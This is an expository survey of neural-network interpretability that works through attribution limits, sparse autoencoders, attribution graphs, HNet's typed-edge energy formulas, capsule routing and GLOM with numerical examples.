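Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both are measured in the worst case over all the models considered. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so it reaches this limit. The proof requires that the class of models include zigzags like B and C, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline extend beyond the neighbourhood of interest.

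Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether trained networks behave as the worst-case theorem allows, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing when used to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods could do better. On images, every method performed at about chance level, although that experiment treated single pixels as features, and few users would ask about a single pixel. They recommend instead choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it, for instance with different incomes.

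*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair in order. For example, one model may rely on a person's age, and another, equally accurate, on their year of birth. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes when retraining switches the model from one feature to the other, a stable ranking is wrong about one of the two models, and a tie leaves the pair unranked.

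These theorems are about scores for inputs, but graphs of internal features have similar problems. A single number on an edge can hide how an effect varies, and equally good ways of dividing a network into features can give different results.

### Splitting a vector into sparse features

Attribution methods score units that somebody has already chosen, such as pixels. A sparse autoencoder looks for new units inside the network. It takes an activation vector x, computes a list of feature activations z, and tries to rebuild x from them:

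z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. In the simplest version, training adjusts E, b and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder uses few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

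Suppose a vision model produces the vector (3, 4, −0.2) for a photograph of a tow truck, and a small autoencoder has learned three features:

- truck: (1, 0, 0)
- hook: (0, 1, 0)
- road: (0, 0, 1)

If the encoder uses the same directions and b is zero, the inner products are 3, 4 and −0.2, so the activations are truck 3, hook 4 and road 0. The rebuilt vector is (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the activity penalty is 0.7 and the total is 0.74. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The list of named features still doesn't record how the hook and the truck are related, for the reasons that apply to any sum of feature directions.

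If the autoencoder gains a fourth feature, "tow truck", with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), that feature alone rebuilds (3, 4, 0) at an activation of 5. The error is the same, but the penalty falls to 0.5 and the total to 0.54. If tow trucks are common in the training data, the autoencoder therefore does better by switching "truck" off for them. The encoder can learn this easily, because the weights (1, −0.75, 0) give "truck" an activation of 3 for a plain truck at (3, 0, 0) and 0 for the tow truck. The "truck" feature then excludes tow trucks, which a reader would not expect from its label.

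Researchers call this feature absorption. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter did not activate on some of them, because more specific features encoded that information instead. Absorption is a particular problem for hierarchies, because a broad category is present whenever a narrower one is, and the training objective rewards merging them.

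The dictionaries are also unstable. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared. Autoencoders with the simple penalty above were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. A dictionary is therefore one possible description of a layer, and a feature found in one training run may be missing from another.

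In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a version of Adebayo's randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on an automated measure of interpretability as features from trained models. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about which words are in its input, and a feature for a particular word is easy to label. A sensible label is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything.

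Results on usefulness have also been mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) compared features by amplifying them in a language model as it continued the words "I think that". Another language model judged whether the text expressed the feature's label and remained fluent. Features made from groups of existing neurons scored better than those from sparse autoencoders at every layer tested.

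### Tracing a graph through a language model

The most detailed recovered graphs come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how a language model reached one output on one prompt. The method first replaces the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with a transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the MLP layers' output rather than its own input. Its features can affect all later layers, and the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.

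The replacement alone is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining errors back in as extra nodes and hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. But as Rudin's COMPAS example shows, two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

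An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D. The edge between them has a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. If another feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes −0.1, the D feature receives 1.2 before its own threshold applies. The contributions add exactly because the method holds fixed everything else that would make the relationship non-linear.

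In one example, the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it writes "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their first letters, to features that promote "DAG". Reversing the activation of the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

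They also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit, another estimates the rough size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph describes the main paths well enough to predict which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

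The graph leaves out some of the computation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain what passes through them. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that cause attention in the original model rather than a replacement model. Anthropic has said that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Other groups have taken up the approach, and Neuronpedia,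 a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

A graph of this kind holds for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build a general one from the transcoder's weights, but superposition made this difficult. Millions of features share the same vectors, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Accounting for how often features are active together made many more of the connections interpretable, but it also strongly changed which connections looked important.

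### Looking for parts and wholes

Attribution graphs record influence rather than how parts make up a whole. Two projects come closer to a part-whole graph. The first, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), builds graphs for single image classes, such as tow trucks. At each layer, it groups image regions that the network represents in similar ways, and each group becomes a node, or concept. To compute an edge, it pushes the earlier layer slightly towards one concept and checks whether the later layer moves closer to another. The edge weight is the share of test regions for which this happens, so 45 regions out of 60 would give a weight of 0.75. A weight of 1 therefore means that the effect is consistent, but the effect can still be very small.

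The tow-truck graph recovered from a network called VGG16 has nodes for wheels and asphalt, which both lead to a node for a wheel on the road. At the final layer, one concept contains the truck and another contains background such as road and trees, and both strongly affect the answer. The graph shows that the network uses the trees, which a designer would have left out of a part-whole graph of a tow truck. It also shows that the edges don't mean "part of", since asphalt is not part of a wheel.

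Kowal and colleagues tested the graph's nodes by suppressing one randomly chosen concept per layer. This reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions in every network they tried. To test the edges, they fed the network the image regions for one concept at a time. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to receive higher scores for it. Both results suggest that the graph reflects the network's computation, but neither measures how much of that computation the graph covers.

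Shafran and colleagues looked for hierarchies in language models by approximating a table of MLP activations as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature made up of a small group of neurons. Y gives the strength of each feature at each token. Its entries can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. Applying the same method to Z, with fewer features each time, merges narrow features into broad ones. In GPT-2, features for individual days merged into features for parts of the week and then into "day of week".

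The features for the seven days share some neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in a larger version of GPT-2 raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 points and lowered the scores of all the other days. So the model builds these features from shared and specific components, at least for days of the week. Shafran and colleagues argue that this also explains why larger autoencoders often split one feature into several, because the splits may follow the model's own structure rather than being a by-product of training the autoencoder.

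For a broader test, they used ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of everyday facts. They looked up relations such as has-a and part-of for 50 nouns and had a language model write 873 sentences about the results, for example that a tire is part of a car. They then built a two-level hierarchy from the model's activations on these sentences and amplified each feature in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of the tokens that narrow features promoted most were also among those promoted by the broad feature above them, compared with 5% for randomly paired features. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

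The hierarchy is clearly not random, but this is weak evidence for part-whole structure. The topics of the sentences came from ConceptNet, but the experiment did not compare the recovered links with ConceptNet's part-of relations. The experiment's measure also suits is-a relations better than part-of relations. A feature for days in general ought to promote "Sunday", but there is no obvious reason why a feature for cars should promote everything that a feature for tires does. These hierarchies also included at most 500 features, while a large transcoder has millions.

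### Putting names on the edges

The edges in these graphs have no names. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, name edges automatically. They ran a biology textbook through one of Google's Gemma models and collected the active autoencoder features. A single sentence can activate thousands, many of which respond to punctuation or formatting. They discarded features that were just as typical of a history and a geology textbook as of the biology one, then used an automated review to keep only those that clearly represented a biological concept.

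They draw two kinds of edge between the remaining features. The first measures how often two features occur together:

(sentences with both) ÷ (sentences with at least one)

One kind of edge measures how often two features occur in the same sentences. If one feature is present in 40 sentences, another in 60, and both in 30, then 70 sentences contain at least one of them, and the edge is 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. The second kind runs from one layer to the next through a transcoder. It is strong when the earlier feature is active, a transcoder unit that reads from it fires, and the later feature that this unit writes to is also active. These conditions make a route plausible, but showing that the model depends on it would take an intervention. Winnicki and colleagues do not present the edges as the model's unique causal structure.

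An automated procedure proposes a short phrase to name each edge's relation, based on sentences in which both features are active and others in which only one is. The second group helps catch misleading names. One edge connected a feature labelled "yellow" with one for national parks, and the sentences showed that the connection was Yellowstone, not colour. Unlike in a built-in graph, the name is a guess made after the edge is found.

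In the sentence-based version of the graph, 87% of the total edge weight connects features from the same chapter. Part of that agreement comes from the method, because the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. The result also describes how the textbook is organised, and a feature could match the chapter divisions perfectly without playing any part in how the model answers a question about biology.

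### Recovered graphs and the four tests

| Graph | A node is | An edge measures | Who names the edge | Behaviour accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | a feature, token, output or error on one prompt | contribution to the next node | nobody | replacement picks the same token on 50% of test prompts |
| Kowal and colleagues | a group of similar image regions | how consistently one concept promotes another | nobody | no overall figure |
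| Shafran and colleagues | a group of neurons | a narrow feature's share in a broad one | nobody | no overall figure; 37–46% overlap in promoted tokens |
| Winnicki and colleagues | a filtered autoencoder feature | co-occurrence, or a likely route between layers | an automated procedure | no overall figure |

Attribution graphs are hard to read until people simplify them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers made the simple diagrams that most readers see by grouping features by hand, and no automatic grouping method covered all the cases they needed. The graphs of Kowal and colleagues are much smaller, with about 20 concepts in the busiest layers and two in the last, but each covers only one class.

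The labels in all four can be inaccurate, because they are interpretations of examples. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" in one attribution graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Shafran and colleagues tested their labels by generating new sentences from each one. A feature passed if it responded more to sentences that matched its label than to neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features passed this lenient test, but some did not.

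The strongest argument for recovered graphs is that they can be faithful to a model that already performs well, and researchers can check this by changing a feature and running the model again. The graphs can also reveal something a designer would have left out, such as the trees behind the tow truck. How far to trust a graph depends on which of these checks researchers have made, and the co-occurrence edges in the biology graph have the least support from them.

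The main evidence for usefulness comes from case studies. Kowal and colleagues examined a photograph of a tricycle that a network had classified as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle graph, but the folding hood and the background matched concepts from the rickshaw graph, which may explain the error. An engineer could test this explanation by covering the hood in the photograph and running the network again. The test doesn't require a graph, but an engineer can use the graph to choose which part of the image to cover.

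## How does a network with typed edges at its lowest level work?

Researchers who recover graphs from trained models start with dense vectors and have to work out afterwards what the nodes and edges mean. *A logical re-conception of neural networks* (Bowen, Granger and Rodriguez, 2023), from Dartmouth College, instead describes a system that turns each input into a graph at the first step and recognises things by comparing edges. The system is called a Hamiltonian logic network, or HNet. In physics, a Hamiltonian gives the energy of a system's state. In HNet, the energy measures how badly an input fits a stored pattern and is zero for a perfect fit. HNet learns without gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that trains most neural networks, and it can run on small whole numbers.

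HNet is a good example of what typed edges contribute at the lowest level because it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Four types of edge

Every node in HNet is either 0 or 1. In a black-and-white image each pixel is a node, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank. An edge joins two neighbouring pixels in a fixed direction, and its type is the pair of values at its ends: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Bowen and colleagues also give the types names from logic. For instance, 11 is AND, because both nodes are true.

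These types carry less information than the typed edges in the car graph. A "part-of" edge between "handle" and "door" tells the reader something new, since a handle could also be next to a door. An 11 edge adds nothing because the values of its two nodes determine its type, so two inputs with the same node values always have the same edges. With nodes for red, blue, square and circle, a red square and blue circle give the same graph as a blue square and red circle, because all six edges are 11 in both. HNet would need nodes such as "red on the left" to tell the pictures apart, and a list of those nodes without edges would distinguish them just as well.

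Bowen and colleagues say that HNet finds part-of and next-to relations, but neither is a type of edge. Next-to comes from the grid, because the designers decide which pixels to link. HNet forms part-of relations by grouping several edges and storing them as one unit. Each edge is then part of that unit, which can itself be part of a larger one.

### Energy as a count of mismatches

To compare an input with one stored edge, HNet computes

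E = ax + 2bxy + cy + k

Here x and y are the input's values at the two nodes, and the four constants depend on the type of the stored edge. The last four columns give the energy for each possible input.

| Stored edge | a | b | c | k | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (NOR) | 1 | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 (NCONV) | 0 | ½ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
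| 10 (NIMPL) | −1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 (AND) | 0 | −½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The energy is 0 when the input has the stored type and 1 when it has any other type. For example, the formula for a stored 11 edge reduces to 1 − xy, which is 0 only if both nodes are 1.

For a pattern with several edges, HNet adds the formulas. Suppose the pattern has three nodes in a row, x, y and z, with a 11 edge from x to y and a 10 edge from y to z. The first edge contributes 1 − xy and the second contributes 1 − y + yz, so

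E = 2 − y − xy + yz

| Input (x, y, z) | First edge (stored 11) | Second edge (stored 10) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 11, match | 10, match | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 11, match | 11, mismatch | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10, mismatch | 00, mismatch | 2 |

The composite energy is therefore the number of stored edges that the input violates, not the number of wrong pixels. The second and third inputs each differ from the stored pattern in one node, but an error in the middle node adds twice as much energy because that node belongs to two edges.

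Bowen and colleagues write the same sum as a matrix. Each edge's a, b and c go into the rows and columns of its two nodes, and where edges share a node, their values for that node are added. The matrix for this pattern has the rows (0, −½, 0), (−½, −1, ½) and (0, ½, 0), with k = 2. For a large image, nearly all entries are zero.

A stored edge can also permit more than one type. If two handwritten 4s match the same pattern but one has 01 where the other has 11, the first node can take either value and the second must be 1, so the energy for that edge is 1 − y. There are sixteen possible sets of permitted types, counting the empty set and the set of all four, and each has its own constants.

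Scoring a state by the constraints it violates is an older idea. *Quantum Language Processing* (2019) describes Harmonic Grammars, in which a function rates the state of a network by adding up how far it breaks each rule of a grammar. Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2024) prove in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that minimising the energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of neural network, corresponds to logical reasoning. HNet uses energy more modestly, to check which stored patterns fit a fixed input.

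A reader can trace the energy score to individual edges. If a pattern has an energy of 3, exactly three of its edges are wrong, and a person can find them by going through the list. Importance scores and heat maps don't guarantee such an exact breakdown.

### From pixels to a digit

Bowen and colleagues first demonstrate HNet on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel has an edge to the neighbours to its right and below it, an image has 1,512 edges. The procedure has five steps.

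1. **Memorise.** The system stores each training image twice, once with only its 10 edges and once with only its 01 edges.
2. **Extract.** It splits each stored copy into connected groups of edges, which Bowen and colleagues call parts.
3. **Compose.** It adds the formulas for the edges in each part. It also makes copies of the part shifted by up to two pixels, so that the part can still match a digit written slightly to one side.
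4. **Score.** It computes the energy of a new image against every part, which gives a list with one number per part.
5. **Classify.** The parts with the lowest energies can vote for the digits they came from. Alternatively, a separate classifier can learn to predict the digit from the list of energies.

The first step discards the 00 and 11 edges, because Bowen and colleagues found that they had little predictive power for digits. The remaining two of the four edge types mark where ink meets blank, so the digit system's parts are pieces of outline rather than strokes.

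They trained on the 32 images of each digit closest to that digit's average, 320 in all, and tested on 8,920. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that maximizes the gap between classes. Its mean accuracy was 69% on raw pixels and 83% on HNet's energies, a difference of about 1,250 test images.

Bowen and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the richer representation. I'd put it less strongly, as the comparison changes several things at once.

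The shifted copies make HNet tolerant of slightly off-centre digits, a tolerance that raw pixels don't provide. Any code for pairs of pixels also provides a simple classifier with combinations that single pixels lack. The experiment has no control that uses shifted pieces of plain image, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the edges. The accuracy is low for MNIST, where ordinary networks trained on all 60,000 training images have long passed 99%, but Bowen and colleagues used far fewer images and say they are not trying to compete.

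The parts are easy to draw on top of an image, and the drawings show that a part corresponds only loosely to anything a person would name. One part fits some handwritten 5s but not others. Another, with only four edges, fits one 9 but not the next. A 3 and a 0 can share a part. A part means only that particular edges appear at about a particular place, and nobody has labelled the parts, so the question of label accuracy hardly arises.

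The choice of classifier matters more for faithfulness. With voting, a person can trace an answer to a few parts and then to individual edges, but a support vector machine's answer depends on how it weighs the whole list of energies, and the drawings don't show that weighting. The 83% accuracy is for the support vector machine, and Bowen and colleagues give no accuracy for voting.

### Credit applications and a second tier

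Unlike pixels, the answers on a loan application have no neighbours. For this kind of data, Bowen and colleagues used a well-known set of German loans, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes and classes each as a good or bad credit risk. They used 300 people for training and 300 for testing, half of them good risks and half bad. They turned the attributes into 81 yes-or-no features, such as "purpose = education", splitting numbers such as age into five ranges. They had no reason to link only some of the features, so they linked every pair, which makes 81 × 80 ÷ 2 = 3,240 edges.

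The system identifies parts using independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals into independent sources. It uses statistics because everything in the graph is connected, so connectedness can't distinguish one part from another. Each component is a group of edges that tend to vary together. The system discards the weaker half of the weights and gives each remaining edge its most heavily weighted type. Then it repeatedly removes the edge that occurs least often alongside the others, until the component has no more than 50 edges, about 1.5% of the total.

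Pruning an attribution graph hides part of a computation that still runs, whereas HNet computes a component's energy from only the edges that remain after pruning. A reader who sees all 50 edges therefore sees everything that determines the score. This makes HNet's pruned graph more faithful than a pruned attribution graph, though a person may not be able to take in 50 edges at once.

The components then become the nodes of a second graph. A threshold turns each energy back into a 0 or 1, and an edge between two components again has one of the four types. An edge of type 11 now means that both components fit the applicant. K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a set number of clusters, groups these edges into second-tier components, and the system prunes them in the same way. The structure can have further tiers.

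In one second-tier component, the main edge requires two similar first-tier components to fit together. Bowen and colleagues interpret both as picking out foreign applicants with no guarantor. Other edges require the absence of two narrower components, one for such applicants with no other instalment plans and one for those with "low credit".

This description looks much weaker as an explanation given the frequencies in the paper's supplement. Of the 300 training applicants, 290 have the feature "is foreign" and 271 have no guarantor, so at least 261 (87%) must have both. The description also does little to separate good risks from bad ones, since "is foreign" applies to 143 of the 150 good risks and 147 of the 150 bad ones. By contrast, 80 of the good risks and only 23 of the bad ones had no checking account. The pruning rule may be partly responsible, because edges between very common features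 are the most likely to occur alongside others. Bowen and colleagues were looking for structure in the data, not the best predictors, and they report no accuracy for the credit task.

The labels are a worse problem, because the popular release of this dataset reverses the code for foreign workers, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tackling Documentation Debt*. Hardly any of the 290 "foreign" applicants were foreign workers. The UCI Machine Learning Repository now offers a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), and warns of severe coding errors in the old one.

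At least two other names in HNet's feature list don't match the dataset's documentation. The list has a "credit score" where the dataset records the loan amount, so "low credit" probably means a small loan. It also has a yearly salary "under zero dm" (Deutschmarks) where the dataset records an overdrawn checking account. A careful reader might notice that a salary can't be negative, but the claim about foreigners is harder to catch because it sounds plausible.

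Fabris and colleagues note that the reversed code doesn't affect numerical results but can produce odd explanations in interpretability work. The mistake was already in the data, and it would also mislead someone using a dense model's importance scores. Still, it shows that a component can be readable and faithful even when its label is the opposite of the truth.

### Categories defined by position

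In the most ambitious part of the proposal, the system forms new categories from relations. If John, Bill and Hal each kissed Mary, it can form a category, written ¢X, for whoever kissed Mary, even if they have nothing else in common. Bowen and colleagues call this a position-based category because membership depends on an entity's place in a relation rather than its features.

The system builds such categories in three steps. Suppose it has seen a cube to the left of a ball, a cone to the left of a ring and a disc to the left of a star. It first clusters these three facts, since all have the form LEFT(x, y). It then merges the arguments:

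LEFT(cube or cone or disc, ball or ring or star)

This already goes beyond the evidence, because it permits nine combinations and the system has seen three. The last step replaces each list with an open category, LEFT(¢X, ¢Y), which can include objects the system has never seen. Bowen and colleagues describe this as abduction, an inference to a general pattern that the data do not strictly support. They expect it to overgeneralize, like a child who says "runned", and to need exceptions later.

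Readers don't have to guess the meaning of such a category from examples, as they would with a sparse autoencoder's features, because the graph defines ¢X as whatever stands to the left of a ¢Y. But that definition is only as good as the relation LEFT, and the published steps start from facts that already contain LEFT. They don't show how to get it from the four binary edge types.

Dense models also do something similar. Word embeddings loosely group words by position, placing words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance.

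Early versions of the method were tried on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, including "faces" made of eyes, a nose and a mouth. Given examples and near misses, the system reduced a large number of links to a small pattern that matched new faces but not wrong arrangements. These are illustrations, with no error rate or count of how often the system formed a bad category.

### The same system as a vector

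Bowen and colleagues also show that HNet can do without its energy formulas. Give each edge four places in a vector, and put a 1 in the place for its type and 0 in the others, an arrangement known as a one-hot code:

- 00: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- 01: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- 10: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- 11: (0, 0, 0, 1)

A pattern with several edges is encoded by joining the edges' codes end to end. The three-node pattern from earlier, whose edges are 11 and 10, becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The input 1, 1, 1 has two 11 edges, so it becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The inner product of these vectors is 1 because one edge matches. The other of the pattern's two edges is violated, which agrees with the energy of 1 in the table.

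In place of a written-out proof, the paper's appendix gives code that computes the scores both ways. The proof is short, though. For a single edge, the inner product is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so the energy is 1 minus the inner product. Adding this up over a pattern with m edges gives

E = m − w·v

where w is the stored vector and v is the input's. An inner product with a stored vector is what an ordinary artificial neuron computes before any threshold. HNet's pattern matching is therefore a layer of ordinary neurons with unusual inputs and weights.

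The car graph and the car vector differ in form, density and naming, but the difference in form doesn't affect what HNet computes. The 1,512 edges can be drawn on a digit or written as a list of 6,048 numbers, and a program can convert either into the other. A person would much prefer the drawing, but the list is readable in principle because each position has a fixed meaning and three quarters of the numbers are zero. Smolensky's grid for "John loves the girl" became readable in the same way, once each person and each role had its own unit.

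The equivalence also shows how the network could become less legible. Bowen and colleagues describe a standard learning rule for the vector version, which moves the stored weights part of the way towards each new input. If the weights move all the way, they copy the input and remain a list of edge types. But if a stored 11 edge moves halfway towards an input with 10, its code becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Each place in the code still has its meaning, but the pattern is now closer to a table of frequencies than a set of definite edges.

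### What is still conjecture

HNet encodes inputs as edges and counts mismatches exactly, and in one small test, a simple classifier did better with its representations than with raw pixels. Bowen and colleagues list "interpretable, 'explainable' representations" among its key characteristics, though elsewhere they write only that the representations are "potentially" more interpretable, and they did not measure interpretability. No one outside the project read the components, predicted an output from them or used them to find a mistake, and there was no comparison with a list of named features.

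They acknowledge that they have done no large-scale training and have not systematically compared ways of finding components. They conjecture that with more data HNet would build deep hierarchies, as large networks do, but with relations such as part-of as well as is-a. Processing time grows only in proportion to the number of edges. This is encouraging for a grid, but less so when every node has an edge to every other, because the 784 pixels of one small digit would then need 306,936 edges.

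There has been little visible follow-up. Bowen and colleagues presented the work at a symposium in March 2023 and posted the same paper to a preprint server in February 2026. Granger's Dartmouth faculty page, *Richard H. Granger, Jr*, lists no later study of HNet. Bowen and Granger did help design a low-power chip for running many small processes in parallel. Hokenmaier, Jurasek and colleagues (2024) report in *Co-design of a novel CMOS highly parallel, low-power, multi-chip neural network accelerator* that the chip is in use in a sensor. Such hardware would suit HNet's simple local operations, but the chip's published description does not present it as a test of HNet.

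## Can neural networks learn parts and wholes that people can inspect?

HNet builds its parts by a fixed procedure. Most researchers who want a vision system to find parts and wholes instead train a neural network. But training usually rewards correct answers, and a network can often give them without dividing the image into parts.

### Votes from parts to wholes

The best-known attempt is the capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. A capsule is a small group of neurons whose activities form a pose vector representing one part or object. The vector's length, always below 1, gives the probability that the part or object is in the image, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and orientation. If a car turns, the direction of its vector should change while the length stays the same.

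Capsules come in layers, with parts below wholes. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, describe how one layer determines the next:

1. **Vote.** The network multiplies each part's pose vector by a learned matrix, which gives a prediction of the whole's pose. There is a separate matrix for every pair of part and whole.
2. **Combine.** For each whole, the network adds up the votes, weighted by coupling coefficients. One part's coefficients for all the possible wholes sum to 1. A squashing function then shrinks a total of length L to a length of 1 − e⁻ᴸ.
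3. **Compare.** The inner product of a vote with the resulting vector measures how well they agree. Good agreement raises the coefficient between that part and that whole.
4. **Repeat.** The network combines the votes again with the new coefficients, usually for a few rounds.

Suppose an image contains a door and a wheel, and the next layer has capsules for a car and a house. The door's pose vector is (0.8, 0.4), and the matrix from door to car has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The door's vote for the car is then

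(2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4, −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) = (2, 0)

If the wheel's vote for the car is also (2, 0), the two parts predict a car in the same pose. Their votes for the house are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which contradict each other.

If all the coefficients start at 0.5, the car's total is (2, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.865, 0). The votes for the house cancel to (0, 0). The door's agreement with the car is 2 × 0.865 = 1.73, and its agreement with the house is 0. Its new coefficient for the car is e^1.73 ÷ (e^1.73 + e^0), or about 0.85. The wheel's coefficient for the car rises by the same amount, so in the second round the car's total grows to (3.4, 0) and its squashed length to 0.97.

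This procedure is called routing by agreement. The 0.85 works like an edge from "door" to "car", and the network recomputes it for every image. A reader could draw the strongest edges to get a tree of parts. The designers fix the layers and the number of capsules, but the training labels give only the class of the whole image, so the network has to learn the part-of relations without labels for them. Each node is still a dense vector, though a short one.

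### Why capsules stayed small

Mitterreiter and colleagues checked whether such trees emerge. They trained 121 versions of the network on small photographs and on handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated or stretched. One version had 16 capsules in each of its first four layers and ten in the last, one per digit, and reached 99.2% accuracy.

In the middle layers, the coefficients hardly changed from image to image, although they would have to change if they recorded each image's parts. A second-layer capsule had, in effect, only 1.7 possible wholes to join in the next layer, so its route was mostly the same whatever the image. Routing varied more just before the output, where the class labels have a direct influence. Many capsules had also stopped responding to any image. On average, only seven of the 16 were still in use in the third layer and six in the fourth. Mitterreiter and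 colleagues attribute this to a training signal that weakens as it passes down through the layers. The lengths of the pose vectors also changed with the viewpoint, although they were supposed to show only whether something was present.

So the network recognised nearly every digit without a tree of parts. The coefficients are faithful, because the network computes with them, but it would be a mistake to read them as part-of relations. Handwritten digits may have few parts to find, but the routing was even more rigid on the photographs. The experiments do not cover every later routing method, but none of those had scaled well either. The best capsule-style network that Mitterreiter and colleagues knew of classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 91% for the best conventional networks at the time.

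Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, attributes the failure to the design of capsules. Each capsule permanently represents one type of part in one region of the image, so the network needs a group of neurons for every type that might appear there. This design also forces a choice about whether a car's headlight and an eye are the same type. If they share a capsule, the network can't use the part to tell a car from a face, but if they have separate capsules, it can't use the similarity in how headlights and eyes are arranged.

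### Islands of agreement

Hinton's alternative, GLOM, replaces capsules for particular types with a stack of vectors at every location in the image, one for each level of the hierarchy. A location on someone's nostril might have vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. Locations that belong to the same thing are supposed to end up with the same vector at that thing's level, and Hinton calls each group of matching locations an island.

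Here are four locations in a picture of a car, with made-up vectors:

| Location | Small part | Large part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the handle | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| on the door panel | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| on the wheel | (1, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| on the road | (−1, 3) | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) |

The handle and the panel match at the middle level, so they belong to one large part. Both match the wheel at the top level, so all three belong to one object. These matches represent the parked car's tree without using any edges.

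The vectors reach agreement gradually. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of four things:

- a prediction from the vector one level below it
- a prediction from the vector one level above it
- its own previous value
- an average of nearby vectors at the same level, in which similar vectors count for more

If these four vectors are (2, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) and the weights are equal, the new vector is (2, 1). The downward prediction also depends on the location, so one network can turn the same face vector into a nose vector in one place and a mouth vector in another. The system would learn by filling in missing regions of images, with an extra reward when the predictions agree. The number of levels is built in, but the system gets no labels for the parts.

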